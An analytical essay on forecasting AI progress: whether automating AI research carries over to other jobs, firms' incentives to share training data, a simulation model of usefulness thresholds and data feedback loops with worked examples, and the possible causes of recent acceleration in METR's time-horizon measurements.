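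Forethought's examples of transfer are convincing evidence that a method can learn a new subject, but weaker evidence about how much data it will need. AlphaZero could play itself millions of times under exact rules, which isn't possible in law or nursing. Transformers can control robots, but only after developers collect a great many recordings. The human brain is the best example of efficient learning that carries over to new subjects. It shows that such a method is possible, but not how soon AI researchers would find one.

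Forethought acknowledges that today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. It is unsure whether ordinary training will close this gap, and relies on some combination of new training methods, artificial data and better learning from text in the model's context window. It also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, on which the rest of its argument depends. Reed presses this point in Transformer, arguing that research involves many skills that people learn only by doing it, such as choosing experiments and running huge computing clusters.

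A lack of data would therefore be a poor reason to rule out rapid progress once an efficient learning method exists. But nobody has yet shown that AI can find such a method inside a data centre, so we can infer little from Forethought's one-year estimate about when AI will learn most jobs.

### Will firms share what AI learns from their work?

Both sides need firms to share data, and the most valuable data are often the hardest to get. If a firm lets an AI company learn from its methods, the AI company may end up selling those methods to the firm's competitors. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

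Forethought expects money to solve much of this, because an AI trained on a firm's data could create more value across the economy than the firm could earn by keeping the data secret. But such deals could fail, as Forethought explains in a footnote. In its example, a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company each make $1 of profit. If all three sell their data, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third company controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4. That leaves the two sellers with $1 between them, so no pair wants to sell without the third. Even if all three agree to sell, at least one gets no more than $3 and could make $4 by holding out while the others sell.

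The AI company can avoid the problem with an exclusive deal, in which it trains a version on one firm's data and lets only that firm use that version. Forethought finds this the more convincing solution but admits that learning would be slower. Exclusive deals would also prevent the pooling that made Patel's argument so powerful. In the example with a thousand equal firms, this would lose the 12 points, or more than a year of research.

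Patel expects AI companies to use both rewards and threats to get customers to let the model learn from their sessions. They might subsidise customers who agree, especially for difficult work, and refuse their best models to those who don't. The threat works only while no rival offers a model of similar quality and promises not to train on the data. It would therefore work best for a company already far ahead of its rivals, and Patel's December essay gave reasons to doubt that any company would have such a lead.

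Legal limits may restrict training on data more than storing it. Forethought points out that firms already trust cloud providers with sensitive records, and that an AI company could train a version of its model inside a customer's own systems. But a hospital that lets a contractor store its files hasn't agreed to let anyone train a general model on them. Employees may also object to having their work recorded to train their replacements.

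### Where the forecasts differ

| What to watch | Reed and Patel | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Other skills, once AI can do most AI research | Reed expects them to stay uneven until AI has worked in those jobs | They follow quickly, and AI can do most work in competitive industries within about a year |
| A learning method developed on digital tasks | Reed expects high test scores and disappointing results at work | It learns real jobs from about as much data as a person needs |
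| The release of the best models | Patel expects earlier releases, so that companies don't lose experience | Large gains in AI research can come before wide release |
| How companies get data | Patel expects discounts for customers who share, and Reed expects AI companies to enter industries themselves | Companies buy recordings or make exclusive deals |

The second row offers the earliest test, because researchers don't have to wait for AI to automate its own development. They could take a method tuned only on software tasks, try it on an unfamiliar job, and compare how many hours of experience the AI and a human trainee need to learn it. If the numbers were close, Forethought's view would gain a lot of support. If the AI needed thousands of times as many hours, even a very capable research system would have to wait for data from the wider economy.

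Early releases and discounts for sharing data would be weaker evidence for Patel's view, since companies also release models early and cut prices to win customers. Both sides expect AI to need some real-world data and disagree mainly about how much and how soon. Transformer describes the difference as one between months after AI automates its own research and perhaps five or 20 years.

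## How should a forecaster model the threshold and the loop?

A forecaster should project how good the product will become without usage data, estimate when it will cross the usefulness threshold, and add the loop's effect from that date. The forecaster should spend the most effort on the first step, because an error there usually changes the forecast more than an error about the loop.

### Choosing the inputs

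The measure of quality should be one that users respond to. Miles driven are unsuitable because they measure data, and benchmark scores can be unsuitable too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks a model can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on this scale with records of real work at two AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. A forecaster who used the benchmark to predict when the threshold will be crossed would expect the crossing far too early.

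The trend from before launch is the best guide to progress made without usage data (g in the small model). The estimate should be a range, since even a well-measured trend can change.

A forecaster should model the threshold as a probability distribution, because nobody can observe it in advance. Break-even calculations, interviews with possible customers, regulators' standards and the quality at which similar products caught on can all narrow the range. If buyers' standards differ widely, the forecaster should model several thresholds, each opening part of the market. The forecast should also include some probability that the product won't reach the threshold within the forecast period.

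Forecasters have to estimate the loop gain, G, from comparable products. In web search it was about 0.006, and very generous assumptions raised it only to 0.2. Nobody has a sound estimate for chatbots or coding assistants. A range of 0 to 0.2 is a reasonable start for an ordinary product, with a longer upper tail for young markets and for AI that learns from its work.

Finally, the forecaster needs limits: how many times usage can grow (M), what share of their value the data lose each year (δ), and how much similar data the developer could get without customers. Let D be the stock of data in multiples of the seed data, so that D is 1 until the crossing. After that, a simulation updates the stock each month:

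new D = D·(1 − δ/12) + (k/12)·min(e^(c(Q − T)), M)

T is the threshold, k is the yearly flow of usage data at the threshold, and c is the demand response. Quality, Q, is the small model's formula, g·t + b·ln D, plus a starting level. The forecaster draws each uncertain input from its range, runs the simulation, and repeats this a few thousand times. Some inputs should be correlated. For example, if a product's errors are dangerous, a high threshold is likely to come with a slow early response to quality.

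### A worked example

Suppose a product's quality is 50 on an open-ended scale and rises 10 points a year without usage data. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 80, so the product will cross it between the end of year one and the end of year three. After that, usage adds ten times the seed data each year, and each tenfold increase in data raises quality by 4 points.

If usage stays constant after the crossing, the gain from data after τ years of use is

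4·log₁₀(1 + 10τ)

The loop adds 4.2 points after one year of use and 5.3 after two. Without it, quality would be 80 at the end of year three. If the threshold is 60, the product has been in use for two years by then and reaches 85.3. If the threshold is 70, it has been in use for one year and reaches 84.2. If the threshold is 80, it has only just crossed and stays at 80. The average over all thresholds is about 83.8, and the middle 80% of outcomes run from 81.9 to 85.1.

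The average path looks smoother than any real path would, because the bursts start at different times and averaging spreads them out. The average rises 11.4 points in year two, 12.4 in year three and 11.4 in year four, whereas every simulated product gains 14.2 points in its first year of use. A forecaster who publishes only the average will seem to have missed the burst when it comes, so it helps to publish a few individual paths as well.

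The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Average forecast for the end of year three |
|---|---|
| The example as described | 83.8 |
| Data lose 30% of their value each year | 83.5 |
| Each added point of quality raises usage by 5% (G = 0.087) | 84.5 |
| Each added point raises usage by 19% (G = 0.3), up to 20 times the initial level | 86.6 |
| The developer starts with ten times as much seed data | 85.5 |
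| Outside progress is 8 points a year | 76.5 |
| Outside progress is 12 points a year | 90.5 |

Raising the loop gain from 0 to 0.3, far above any estimate for search, adds less than 3 points to the forecast. Raising or lowering outside progress by a fifth moves the forecast by about 7 points, partly because it changes when the product crosses the threshold. At 8 points a year, there is a 30% chance that the product hasn't crossed by the end of year three, while at 12 it has certainly had at least six months of use by then.

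More seed data raises the forecast, but it lowers the average gain from use by the end of year three from 3.8 points to about 1.5.

### Four shapes with the same first year

Once a system crosses the threshold, its quality can follow four broad paths. It can stay on the old trend if usage data add nothing. It can jump once and then return to the old trend. It can settle into a lasting, faster trend. Or each year's improvement can be larger than the last until the market fills and growth slows.

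The next table shows the points gained since the crossing. The one-time gain comes from the worked example with constant usage. The lasting trend is a straight line rising about 14.2 points a year, the slope that a loop gain of 0.29 would eventually produce.

The runaway case has a loop gain of 1.2. Each point of quality raises usage by 5%, with total usage capped at 20 times its initial level. A tenfold increase in data adds 55 points of quality instead of 4. Customers at first supply new data equal to only 13% of the seed data per year, chosen so that all three loops give the same result after one year.

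| Time since the crossing | Unchanged trend | One-time gain | Lasting faster trend | Runaway, then saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 1 year | 10.0 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 2 years | 20.0 | 25.3 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| 3 years | 30.0 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 54.3 |
| 5 years | 50.0 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 99.7 |
| 10 years | 100.0 | 108.0 | 141.7 | 173.2 |

At six months the three loops are within 1.3 points of each other, and the one that will eventually add the most is slightly behind. A big early burst of improvement is therefore poor evidence of compounding, and may be evidence against it.

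Even the unchanged trend is hard to rule out early, because one unusually good model release could add 4 points in a year without any help from users, and the next release might be disappointing.

The second year is more informative, with quality rising by 11.1 points in the one-time case, 14.2 in the lasting case and 17.2 in the runaway case. In the runaway case, the market fills after a little over three years, and annual growth in quality peaks at about 26 points in the fourth year. By the tenth year, it has fallen to 13 points and is still slowing. A forecaster who extrapolated from the fourth year's growth would overestimate later quality, and would be as wrong as one who ignored the loop at launch.

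Plotting quality against the logarithm of accumulated data, instead of the date, can help separate the effect of data from that of research, but only if the data's growth rate varies. Suppose data grow tenfold every year and quality rises 14 points a year. Research could be contributing 10 points and data 4, or the other way round, and the curve would look the same.

Research on learning curves in manufacturing has the same difficulty. When output grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative output soon grows at that rate too, so falling costs fit the passage of time as well as they fit experience. A forecaster can tell the two explanations apart when use changes for some unrelated reason, such as a price cut, a ban in one country or a new default setting, though a controlled comparison is better.

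### How often do trends jump?

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of transatlantic messages. The group counted a jump as large if it delivered at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate all at once. Ten events clearly did so in at least one trend, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and a new class of superconductors.

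On average, a trend had one of these clear, large jumps about every 1,000 years, which implies a chance of roughly 0.3% in any three-year period. This rate is rough because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps, which raises it, and some of their records cover thousands of years in which little changed, which lowers it. Most of the jumps they found came after 1800.

The burst of 4.2 points in the worked example equals five months of ordinary progress, whereas AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years. It found none in its two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition. The low base rate is therefore a reason to doubt a forecast in which deployment suddenly makes AI vastly better, but it is little evidence about whether a loop could bring a product forward by a few months.

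Changes in the rate of progress were more common. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 15 trends with at least one sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before its jump in the 1980s and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a real jump should think it more likely that progress will stay faster, although the pattern comes from jumps far larger than the one in the example.

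Some jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, was around four times as fast as the best ocean liner's. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold, cutting the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that someone following the speed and range of rockets could have seen that jump coming.

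In both cases, the record jumped because a technology that had already been improving became eligible for it, and no data loop was needed. An AI product's sales can jump in the same way when the product crosses the usefulness threshold, even if its quality stays on the same trend, so a jump in revenue is weak evidence that the product has begun to improve faster. The simulation tracks quality and usage separately for this reason.

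### Why are AI models improving faster?

AI agents have recently gained many users and have also been improving faster, which may look like an effect of the loop. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the original trend as a doubling every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold on the old trend.

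The timing doesn't fit the loop well. In January, METR (2026) had already estimated doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November figure is about 110 days. Much of the change therefore seems to have happened by 2024 or 2025, before most of the recent growth in the use of agents.

Some of the apparent speedup may come from the measurement. When METR added and corrected tasks for the January update, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the time-horizon estimates for old versions of GPT-4 dropped by a third or more. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had times measured from people, and METR estimated the rest.

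The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Moving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through this easier range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour, so part of the apparent speed-up in those years may reflect the choice of scale.

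But measurement probably can't explain everything. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. METR's human testers may also have been more skilled on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, but this is untested.

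Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis, put the current pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training used a sizeable part of computing budgets. By November the pace had not slowed, but the prediction also covers 2027. The pattern of the gains fits this explanation. Models have improved most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, while METR's staff had models design evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But usage data could produce a similar pattern, since coding is also where users' feedback is clearest.

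The most direct evidence on causes concerns AI's help with research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

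*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI assistance accounted for 80% of that 0.9 increase, all other changes together accounted for 0.18. That is less than a tenth of the current pace, and new usage data could account for only part of it.

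This calculation rests on a guess that outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The comparison also can't show how much usage data had contributed to the earlier pace. Anthropic began asking personal users for permission to train on their chats in autumn 2025, just as the measured acceleration starts, which makes the two changes hard to separate.

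The same results show how hard the four shapes are to separate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, with no change in the trend, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits the points with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That multiple is lower than METR's 1.9 because the jump accounts for some of the progress. A year of data isn't enough to choose between the two.

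Deployment can also speed up progress by bringing in revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue pays for computing power to build better models, which earn more revenue. Use and progress would therefore rise together even if the companies kept no usage data.

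| Possible cause of faster progress | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Usage data | A model trained without recent usage data falls clearly behind an otherwise identical one |
| AI help with research | Teams with the same computing power make slower progress when they work without AI |
| More reinforcement learning | Progress slows once this training takes up much of the computing budget |
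| Revenue that buys computing power | Progress follows spending, including at companies that don't train on customers' data |
| Changes in measurement | The speed-up shrinks when researchers score old and new models on one fixed set of tasks |

Comparing fields could also help show whether usage data is the main cause of the recent acceleration. If it is, fields where developers collect many informative logs should have sped up more than equally checkable fields with few users. No published comparison tests this, though METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends outside software, at different levels.

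### Do published forecasting models include usage data?

The best-known models of AI progress give usage data little or no separate role. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass people at almost all mental work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes Thomas Kwa's simpler version, which has eight parameters instead of 33. In Kwa's comparison of the two, progress comes from researchers' labour, computing power, better software and, in the larger model, good judgement about which experiments to run, with no input for customers' data.

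Kwa's main equation is

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

In this loop, which can run without customers, S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the same labour achieves more. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β determines how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

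In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the wider economy from the research group Epoch AI, the use of AI contributes to further progress through investment. According to its documentation, investment pays for the computing power to train and run more capable AI, which automates more work and so supports further investment. Tom Davidson's takeoff model also centres on computing power, research and automation, but it assumes that spending will grow faster once enough firms recognise what AI could be worth, rather than deriving investment from the profits they expect.

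Leaving out usage data may be a smaller flaw than it seems, because Kwa's estimate of current software progress, fivefold a year, already includes whatever companies have learned from their users. Adding a term for the whole data feedback loop would count that contribution twice. A forecaster needs a separate term only for a change in the loop, such as agents crossing the threshold in a new occupation or a company starting to train on data it used to exclude.

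Kwa's model could include such a change by multiplying AI's effective computing power for each kind of work by the amount of usage data raised to an exponent. This factor would stay at 1 until AI crosses the threshold for that work. But every new parameter needs evidence. Kwa criticises the AI Futures Model because one hard-to-measure parameter, which governs whether growth in task length speeds up, can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. A loop gain chosen without evidence could make a forecast similarly unreliable.

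### When to revise the forecast

It helps to write down in advance which observations would change the forecast, and by how much. Otherwise a forecaster can easily explain away a slow launch or treat a good first quarter as a new trend. The numbers in the table refer to the worked example.

| Observation | Revision |
|---|---|
| The product reaches 70 and still has few users | Rule out thresholds below 70, which lowers the average for year three from 83.8 to 82.8 |
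| A version trained without usage data does just as well | Remove the loop's contribution, which lowers the forecast to 80 |
| In a randomised test, people given a better version use it much more | Raise the demand response |
| Quality rises as much in the second year of use as in the first | Give more weight to a lasting faster trend, after checking whether research also sped up |
| A rival with few users reaches the same quality | Credit more of the progress to research and purchased data |
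| Usage stops growing | Expect the yearly gains from data to shrink, even if the first ones were large |

One new measurement rarely justifies a large revision. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra judged the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original prediction, although they used a new and harder set of tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.
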